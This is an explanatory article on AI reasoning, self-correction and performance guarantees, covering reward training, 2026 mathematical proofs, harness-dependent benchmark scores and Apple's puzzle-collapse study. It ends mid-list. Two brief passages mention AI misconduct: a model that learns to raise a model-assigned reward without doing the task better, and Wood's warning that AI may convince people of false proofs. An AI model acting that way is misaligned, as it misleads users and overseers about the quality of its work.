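# Can AI systems reason and correct themselves, and what does that mean for performance guarantees?

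## What do reasoning, self-correction and a performance guarantee mean here?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Since 2024 developers have also released reasoning models, which are language models trained further to write out long working before they answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialised reasoning systems have achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but that leading systems still struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt, according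 to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*.

Whether AI systems reason, and whether they can find and fix their own mistakes, affects what anyone can promise about a system before people rely on it. People on different sides of the debate often use the same words to mean different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

### How a language model writes

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ₋₁, it assigns a probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) to every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-word answer takes several hundred repetitions. In the initial training, developers adjust the model's weights so that it gives more probability to the tokens that came next in an enormous body of text, which means minimising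 −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). This formula doesn't measure truth, so the training improves a model's arithmetic only as far as arithmetic helps it predict the text.

Researchers call a model's written reasoning a chain of thought. Each token the model writes goes back in as input, so it can use an intermediate result it has written down in later steps. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect with a riddle about something "dark as night in the morning light" that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and gave a strained justification for each line. A reasoning model went through the lines, listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle as candidates, compared how well each fitted, and answered "a coffee bean".

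The chance that a model gives answer a to question x is p(a | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(a | x, c), where c is the model's working and the sum covers all the workings it might write. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the role of the working as making the right answer more likely. The equation holds even if a reader would not accept c as an argument, and researchers dispute how faithfully the working reflects the computation behind the answer.

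### How training produces a reasoning model

In 2022 researchers got ordinary models to write out their reasoning by prompting alone, with worked examples or an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning models are trained to do it. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts many problems and an automatic check of the final answer decides which attempts to reinforce. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. To produce it, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started with a model that had only had its initial training and ran 10,400 steps of the following procedure.

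At each step the model wrote 16 complete attempts at each of 32 questions. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran submitted code against test cases, and gave a reward for a correct result. It gave another reward, with equal weight, for putting the working between the required markers. The procedure then scored each attempt against its siblings:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

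Suppose all 16 attempts keep the format and four of them are right. The right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, within limits on how much one update can change the model. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a starting model that sometimes guesses correctly, as Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

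Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The worked solutions also grew longer and began to include checks and fresh attempts that nobody had written into the training.

The reward does not assess the intermediate steps. As *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) puts it, the method reinforces any steps that end in a correct answer. Guo and colleagues count this as a strength because a model that copies human solutions may never surpass them. Kambhampati sees a problem because dead ends and digressions on the way to a correct answer are rewarded as much as the steps that produced it, so a higher score is weak evidence about the process.

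Some evidence supports him. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in this way on 40 puzzle-like tasks. They deleted the final answer from each working and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without it. If the working is sufficient, the second model should reach the same answer both times. Accuracy improved with training, but the workings became less sufficient on 17 of the 40 tasks. A little supervised training on good worked solutions beforehand could fix this. The finding is therefore evidence against rewarding answers alone, at least in small models, and not against reasoning models in general.

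### Three meanings of "it reasons"

"It reasons" can mean that a system gets the right answers on problems that people solve by reasoning. Kambhampati thinks AI researchers mostly use it in this sense, to mean that a model does well on reasoning benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems. It can also mean that the system's steps follow from one another, which is close to the word's ordinary meaning and to Quanta Magazine's working definition. A third meaning is that the system applies a method that carries over to new cases. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told the magazine that he wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

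A pupil can answer every question on a test correctly without reasoning validly. Suppose he simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 on the top and bottom, which gives the correct answer, 1/4. He does the same with 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98 and gets 1/5, 2/5 and 4/8, which are also correct. He would score 100% on a test of these four fractions. But striking out a shared digit is not the same as dividing by a common factor, so none of his steps follows from the one before. The method also fails on other fractions. For example, it turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. Apart from trivial cases such as 22/22 or 10/20, those four fractions and their inverses are the only ones with two-digit numbers for which it works.

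The trick is a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the test examples but is not the rule the test was meant to elicit. A pupil can also write valid steps without knowing a general method. A second pupil writes 16/64 = (16 × 1)/(16 × 4) = 1/4. Every step is valid, but if he has memorised that line, he may not know how to simplify 34/85.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested whether the methods language models use on familiar tasks transfer to unfamiliar versions. For example, addition in base 9 works like ordinary addition, except that you carry at nine instead of ten, so 35 + 46 is 82 rather than 81. A system that has the general procedure should do about equally well in both bases. The researchers also asked for the number after a given one in base 9, to distinguish models that couldn't do the addition from those that hadn't understood the instruction.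 Across 11 tasks altered in similar ways, GPT-4 and three other models of the time mostly performed above chance, but consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar versions.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, does not by itself close the gap. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the score of a model with 7 billion weights trained this way fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when problems contradicted familiar rules. When given a new order of operations in arithmetic, it kept using the usual one. All these models are far weaker than the leading ones of 2026. Their results show that a model can fit one meaning without fitting another, but not how large the difference is in current systems.

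Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished performance, the score on a test, from competence, the general ability that the test is meant to measure. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who cheats and passes without the knowledge, and another who has the knowledge but fails from anxiety. A score can therefore overstate or understate competence, but according to the paper, people who study language models almost always worry only about overstatement. DeepSeek's model shows why understatement matters too. When the researchers let it answer each contest problem many times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%, even though its weights had not changed.

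### Tasks with a check, and corrections without one

A task is checkable if an agreed procedure can judge its answers right or wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual procedures: comparison with a known answer, a compiler, a unit test (a small program that runs another program and inspects the result), and a proof checker. Whether a task is checkable doesn't depend on its difficulty. Even the proof of a research-level theorem is checkable once someone writes it in a formal language that a proof checker accepts, but the same proof in ordinary prose needs an expert reader because there is no answer key to compare it with. A check can also cover less than the task's full goal. For example, a program can pass every test and still contain a fault that none of them covers.

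In an ill-defined task, nobody has fixed in advance the goal, the permitted steps or the standard of success. Examples include advising a family on the care of an elderly parent and deciding which of two research programmes to fund. Many tasks fall between well-defined and ill-defined. Guo and colleagues report that they could not build a dependable reward for writing, and they warn that when another model assigns the reward, the model in training tends to learn ways to increase it without doing the task better. The training that made reasoning models strong therefore applies most directly to tasks whose results can be checked. How much it improves performance on other tasks is an empirical question.

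Self-correction can happen with or without outside feedback. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its answer using only its own abilities. In their version, the model answers, reviews its answer, then answers again using the review. Outside feedback is information about the answer from another source, such as a person, another model, a search engine or a program that runs the code.

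Confusing the two can make a model look better at self-correction than it is. Some early experiments stopped the loop as soon as an answer key showed that the answer was right. The model therefore couldn't change a correct answer to a wrong one, so its score could rise but not fall. Huang and colleagues found that the reported gains vanished without the key. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that an improvement with outside feedback does not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

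Recognising a mistake and repairing it are separate abilities, and a system could have either without the other. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a borderline case. It began writing "wait" partway through its working and redoing a step before giving a final answer. The revision is intrinsic because the model has no outside information at that point, but it learned the habit in training that relied on an answer key throughout.

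### What a guarantee would say

A performance guarantee is a justified claim that a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. These guarantees come in two forms.

- **Universal:** for every input in D, property P holds.
- **Statistical:** with confidence 1 − δ, the failure rate is at most ε.

In the universal form, D is a set of inputs, and a single counterexample disproves the claim. For example, a chip maker can guarantee that an adding circuit outputs the correct sum for every pair of 32-bit numbers, with a stated rule for overflow. The statistical form needs a distribution, a description of which inputs occur and how often. The failure rate is the chance that P fails on an input drawn from that distribution, and δ is the risk that an unlucky sample leads the tester to a wrong conclusion. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, a firm could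 claim that its system gets at most one invoice in a thousand wrong, without identifying which ones. Its testing method would lead to a wrong conclusion at most one time in twenty.

Either form of guarantee holds only for D. The pupil who strikes out digits satisfies a universal guarantee if D contains only his four fractions, so a guarantee requires neither valid steps nor a general method. It does require D to match the inputs the system will receive. When those inputs differ from the ones used in training or testing, which researchers call distribution shift, the guarantee no longer applies, though the system may still work.

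Both forms also need a P. Nobody can write down a full P for an ill-defined task, so a guarantee can cover only a narrower property, such as a letter staying under 300 words or never containing a patient's name.

### The argument for doubt

With these terms in place, the case against promising anything about current systems runs as follows.

1. Outside checkable tasks, current systems reason unreliably.
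2. They cannot reliably notice their own errors.
3. Nobody can read the method by which they reach their answers.
4. Therefore nobody can guarantee how they will behave.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) stated that researchers could not explain in human-understandable terms how general-purpose AI systems arrive at their outputs, and that no existing technique provided quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose systems.

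Each premise rules out one way to get a guarantee. A system that reasoned reliably would seldom need correcting. One that reasoned badly but detected its errors could withhold doubtful answers, and the answers it did give might still be trustworthy. If people could read the system's method, they might be able to prove something about it, as they do for the adding circuit.

Even so, the conclusion follows only if there is no other way to get a guarantee, and there are at least two candidates. Testing a system on a random sample gives a statistical guarantee without requiring anyone to look inside it, and an outside checker can reject bad outputs regardless of how they were produced. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who is often critical of claims about AI reasoning, told Quanta Magazine that nobody knows, for example, what associations AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting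 the shapes of proteins, relies on, but that they seem to work. She still wants AI systems to get right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them where their answers can't be checked.

The argument also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that current systems cannot reason at all. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is close to this: reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which is between pattern matching and reasoning but nearer to pattern matching. He grants that they produce real results. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view, that his company's model reasons as a human would. The weak version is only that nobody can say when these systems will fail. Bengio and colleagues lend it support when they write that developers cannot fully predict how a model will behave.

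Neither version implies the other. Engineers know exactly where a pocket calculator goes wrong, even though it does not reason. An experienced surgeon does reason, but nobody can predict in which operation she will make a mistake. So an Olympiad medal or a new theorem can count heavily against the strong version without affecting the weak one.

The weak version matters more for guarantees, and which guarantees it rules out depends on how one reads it. If it means that nobody can tell which inputs will cause a failure, it rules out a universal guarantee over any broad range of inputs, but a statistical one may still be possible. If it means that nobody knows even how often failures will occur in use, it rules out the statistical guarantee too.

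## How far do current systems reason when answers can be checked?

The claim that AI systems cannot reason at all is easiest to test in mathematics, because experts or a program can check whether an argument is valid, whatever produced it. In 2026, language models produced several valid arguments that no person had found. Outside mathematicians have most openly discussed the one about the planar unit distance problem.

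### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each interior point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

Erdős did better by using a longer distance in the grid. Twelve grid points lie at distance 5 from any interior point, because 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4². If you shrink the grid by a factor of five, those distances become 1 and the n points give about 6n pairs. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so each interior point has 16 neighbours at distance √65, which gives about 8n pairs. Larger grids allow the use of numbers with more such sums, and the count reaches n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C.

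The extra term in that exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so the maximum would be n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, there are arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1. The proof starts by treating each grid point as a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced this number system with a sequence of larger ones. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version, roughly as follows.

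1. Take a number system in which each element has f coordinates, all of them complex numbers.
2. Find many elements whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. Adding one of these to another element moves every coordinate by exactly one unit.
3. Collect the elements with a fixed denominator whose coordinates all lie within a fixed bound. Many of the moves from step 2 lead from one collected element to another.
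4. Keep one coordinate of each element. A complex number is a point in the plane, so the result is a flat arrangement in which those moves still have length 1.

The arrangement has at most Bᶠ points and at least Aᶠ/2 pairs of points at unit distance, where A and B are fixed and A is larger than B. Twice the number of pairs is therefore at least the number of points raised to the power log A / log B. This exponent is greater than 1 and stays the same however large f becomes.

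Erdős kept one number system and used more prime numbers as the grid grew, while the new proof keeps the primes fixed and lets the number system grow. Will Sawin, one of the paper's nine contributors, says people missed this because replacing Erdős's number system with any other single one only gives his old bound again, so there is no apparent reason to try a sequence of them.

### Who checked it, and what the model contributed

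OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, a mathematician who knew the relevant number theory, to check the proof, and he soon concluded that it was correct. He and eight others then published the shorter and more general version. Sawin noticed that one prime was enough where the model had used several, and he later showed that δ can be 0.014. The model's proof had given no value for δ. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a translation of the argument into Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. The translation assumes two older theorems without proving them.

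It is harder to establish how the model found the proof. OpenAI describes a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no added software to search through proof strategies. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, observed that the model spent most of its working looking for a counterexample and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea. The public cannot check such observations against the raw text of the model's reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine, the published version is a "rewritten summary" that two human experts made with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. The summary is weak evidence of how the model found the proof, though this does not affect the proof's validity.

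The mathematicians also disagree somewhat about how original the proof is. Its main tools were already in the literature. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, tried to estimate how many hints an expert would have needed to find it, such as to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and then try number systems of increasing size with primes that stay small. He thought the full list would be fairly short, though he called this wild speculation. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts would have found the counterexample with similar effort, but that nobody had a reason to assemble them. Jacob Tsimerman, however, had briefly tried to build a counterexample and failed. He had thought of letting the number systems grow, but found the idea hard to control.

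These assessments are relevant to Subbarao Kambhampati's hypothesis that reasoning models perform approximate retrieval from their training text. The model cannot have retrieved the whole proof, because nobody had written it. It may have assembled the proof from familiar parts, but mathematicians often do the same, and Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. If "retrieval" includes this kind of work, the term no longer distinguishes what the model did from much of what people call reasoning.

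### The Riemann hypothesis

A harder problem followed in November. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern the distribution of the prime numbers. It states that every zero is either a negative even integer or a complex number with real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude, the company's model. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the statement and the proof were correct. (Mathlib is Lean's library of mathematics.)

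Alpöge took part in the discovery. In the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that he chose two ideas to combine and guided the work to the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The result is therefore stronger evidence than the unit distance proof that models can help solve hard problems, but weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. Wood's point about assembling the right experts is also weaker here. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, said in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* that he didn't think any human was about to find the proof.

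Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of the Riemann hypothesis proof that runs to about 76,000 lines, and that a 265-page account for human readers still had gaps. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said that nobody yet fully understood the proof.

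### From known answers to open problems

Unlike famous proofs, which are single cases, benchmarks measure how often systems succeed, though only on the problems that someone chose to include. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025. The best score on its 50 research-level problems was then about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI reported 98% for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had released a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems that June, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors on that scale could explain only part of the rise.

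Somebody already knew the answer to every Tier 4 problem. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, instead tests models on 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without internet access, in one attempt that costs at most $300 and takes at most 72 hours of working time. Astra resolved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

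A model that got almost full marks on one test thus scored 3% on another in the same field. The main reason is probably the choice of problems, since most of Bloom's had gone unsolved for decades. The 3% may also understate the model's mathematical ability, because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on standard results that Mathlib lacks. Results were in between on problems of intermediate difficulty. In the second round of the First Proof project, four AI systems attempted ten problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but never published, and referees passed at least one solution for seven of the ten.

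Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it resolved three more conjectures. One of them, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, there are sets whose largest number is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

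The repeated attempts give rare evidence of how consistent such a model is. Astra resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It resolved the 1931 conjecture in two of four attempts, and each of the remaining two in one of three. It failed to resolve another 56 conjectures in a total of 172 attempts. The numbers are small, but they suggest that success depends far more on the problem than on luck in a particular run. An average of 3% is therefore a poor guide to Astra's chance of resolving any given conjecture.

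People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), so 3% is not an upper limit. Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning without proofs, using small turn-based games. The games come with no instructions, so players have to learn what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline results for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

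The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game, carries out its moves and controls which earlier text it can still use. The Standard harness lets the model save notes for later moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

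ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures also come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. TNW also found that a widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixed the two harnesses and so exaggerated the improvement between the models.

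The model deserves some of the credit for the higher score, because the Provider Adapter only keeps the model's own earlier work available and contains no rules or solutions for the games. The Standard score also measures a real ability, which is how well the model performs when it has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize uses that score to compare models from different companies and expects a future general AI to succeed under those conditions.

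Other harnesses provide more than memory. When Astra could run code during the games, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners, and ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together. In the FrontierMath Erdős attempts, the model could use Lean to test a draft before submitting it. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes software that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro through 15 rounds of work on the unit distance problem without internet access. The software carried partial results and objections from each round to the next. The system produced a 22-page draft and independently arrived at the central design of OpenAI's solution, although OpenAI says its own model needed no such scaffolding.

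A guarantee about a model's performance must also specify the harness the model runs in. Between the two versions of ARC-AGI-3, changing what the model could retain moved its score by 36 percentage points, with the same weights and effort setting.

### Successes without the failures

A single valid new proof shows that a system can produce one, so the results of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that current systems can only return what somebody has already written. They are not enough to estimate how often the systems fail, because ten announced solutions could come from twenty attempts or two thousand.

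Companies seldom publish how often their systems fail. Terence Tao, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), complains that developers announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the computing cost and the amount of human help. OpenAI found the unit distance proof while running its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement omits the size of the collection and the number of failures. It later measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing, but it already knew that a model could solve that problem. After OpenAI announced ten more results in August, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged unsuccessful attempts on other major problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company did not disclose how many.

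FrontierMath Erdős avoids this problem because its authors fixed the list in advance and reported every result. However, its failure rate only measures how often a model failed to produce a proof that the checker accepted. Astra failed in 66 attempts, but none of them led anyone to receive a false proof as a true one. Someone who asks the same model for a proof in ordinary prose has no checker to reject false proofs. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and that mathematicians are not ready for this.

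The successes are also a poor guide to which tasks will cause failures. A person who can prove a deep theorem can usually solve much simpler problems that need the same skills. It isn't safe to assume the same of language models, because some have solved short versions of a puzzle and then failed completely on longer ones with the same rules.

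## Why do reasoning models fail on longer versions of puzzles they can solve?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), published by Apple researchers in June 2025, is the best-known evidence that reasoning models fail on long problems even when they can solve short ones of the same kind. The researchers used puzzles because they could make a puzzle longer without changing its rules and check every move with a simulator. Contest mathematics lacks both advantages, and a model may have seen the problems in training. The researchers noticed, for example, that models did worse on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one, although people did better.

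### Apple's experiment

The researchers chose four puzzles, each with a size N that they could increase.

- Tower of Hanoi: N disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs. The player moves the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: N red and N blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty space between them. They must change places by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour.
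- River Crossing: N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless his own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a target stack and may move only the top block of a stack.

The number of moves grows at a different rate in each puzzle. To move N disks in the Tower of Hanoi, you move the top N − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the N − 1 onto it. If M(N) is the number of moves, then M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1 with M(1) = 1, which gives M(N) = 2ᴺ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Checker Jumping with N checkers of each colour takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 when N is 4. River Crossing with three pairs takes 11 moves.

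Shojaee and colleagues compared models that write out their reasoning with closely related models that do not: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also ran OpenAI's o3-mini in experiments that needed only final answers. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. An answer counted as correct if every move was legal and the last position was the goal, even if a shorter solution existed.

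On small puzzles, the models without written reasoning did as well as or better than the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero, although the reasoning models could handle larger puzzles before this happened. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved the Tower of Hanoi in 18.2% of attempts with eight disks and almost never with nine.

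The written reasoning shows some of what went wrong. On easy puzzles, the models often found the right answer early and then kept going. In one attempt with two disks, Claude found the three-move solution and went over it six more times. On medium puzzles, the models tended to find the right answer late, after several wrong ones, and on the largest they never found it. In an attempt at River Crossing with only two pairs, Claude rejected three legal sequences of moves as violations and then accepted a crossing that left an actor with the wrong agent.

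Three findings are harder to explain than the collapse. The models reasoned more as the puzzles got larger until just before the collapse, and then reasoned less, although most of their token budget was still available. This drop was largest in o3-mini and smallest in Claude. When the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models still failed at about the same sizes. Claude often made around 100 correct moves on the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks before its first mistake, but on River Crossing with three pairs it went wrong at about the fourth of 11 moves.

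Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and therefore in models' training data. Whatever the cause, the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model. The researchers conclude that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

### The objections and Apple's replies

One reply, Lawsen's short comment *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributed the failures to the experiment's design. Lawsen credits Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing. Apple's researchers responded to the comment and other criticism in a revised version of their paper.

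One objection is that the answers were too long to write down. Lawsen estimates that a move takes about 10 tokens, so a solution for N disks takes about 10 × (2ᴺ − 1) tokens. Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000, but thirteen need about 82,000. No model could therefore have passed with thirteen disks or more, and Apple has since removed those sizes. But the models already failed at eight or nine disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,500 to 5,100 tokens.

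Lawsen argues that models cut long answers short before they reach their output limit, and cites a replication on Twitter in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. This would explain incomplete lists of moves but not wrong moves. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 255 moves, Shojaee and colleagues typically found the first wrong move around move 40 or 50.

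Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council tested the length objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time continuing from the resulting position, and made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. Gemini still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal.

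So the length of the answer can't be the whole explanation, at least for that model. But ten attempts per size is a small sample, and asking for the solution in pieces may add its own difficulty, because after a legal but unhelpful move the model has to continue from a position that the standard solution never reaches.

Lawsen was right that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The original experiment marked models down for failing to get six or more pairs across in a boat for three people. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain that a boat for k people can take N pairs across only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, so a boat for three can take at most five pairs. Apple's revised version stops at five pairs, and its researchers reply that most models already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

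That reply is fair for the models Apple tested, but not for all reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two, and it reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. The version with 100 pairs is easier than it sounds, because one pair can act as the crew and ferry the other 99 pairs across one by one, which keeps every actor with his own agent. The solution repeats the same round trip, for a total of 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of crossings work.

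Another objection is that the models knew the solution and failed only at writing it out. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Most of the programs were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, although the solution has 32,767 moves. Lawsen admits that there were too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to know whether a model can carry out the steps itself.

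The two experiments measure different abilities. A correct program shows that the model can produce the method, perhaps from memory, while a correct list of moves shows that it can carry out the method without error. Someone who knows long multiplication may still make a mistake multiplying two 50-digit numbers. Mistakes in carrying out the method matter less if the model can run the programs it writes.

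Apple's test with the supplied algorithm is the best evidence that the models had trouble carrying out the steps. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt contained the full recursive method, so the model didn't have to work out a method itself. But the pseudocode for Checker Jumping tries every possible move in turn and backs out of dead ends, so the model still has to search for the right moves. The lack of improvement on that puzzle is therefore weaker evidence than Shojaee and colleagues suggest.

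Some critics blamed chance, because a model normally picks each token partly at random and will eventually make an unlucky choice in a long answer. Setting the model's temperature to zero removes this randomness by making the software always take the most probable token. Apple's researchers reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and it did worse. It collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, and in Blocks World at four blocks instead of 30. With the usual randomness, it had solved the four-block puzzle in 44.1% of attempts.

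Random token choices therefore did not cause the collapse, and they sometimes helped. But the Blocks World result is weak evidence because each size of that puzzle has only one starting position. At temperature zero, the attempts are practically identical, so a score of zero amounts to one failure. Removing the randomness also does not prevent mistakes that occur when the most probable token is wrong.

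### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right with probability p and its errors are independent, it completes n moves without a mistake with probability pⁿ. The table gives the result for the Tower of Hanoi.

| Reliability per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 15 disks (32,767 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
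| 0.999 | 97% | 77% | 36% | practically 0 |
| 0.9999 | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 4% |

A model that makes one mistake per thousand moves will usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but almost never with fifteen. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. That chance falls from 77% at eight disks to 60% at nine, 36% at ten, 13% at eleven and 2% at twelve. Performance can therefore collapse suddenly without any sudden change in how the model works.

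The formula makes several assumptions:

1. Every move is equally risky.
2. A mistake does not make later mistakes more or less likely.
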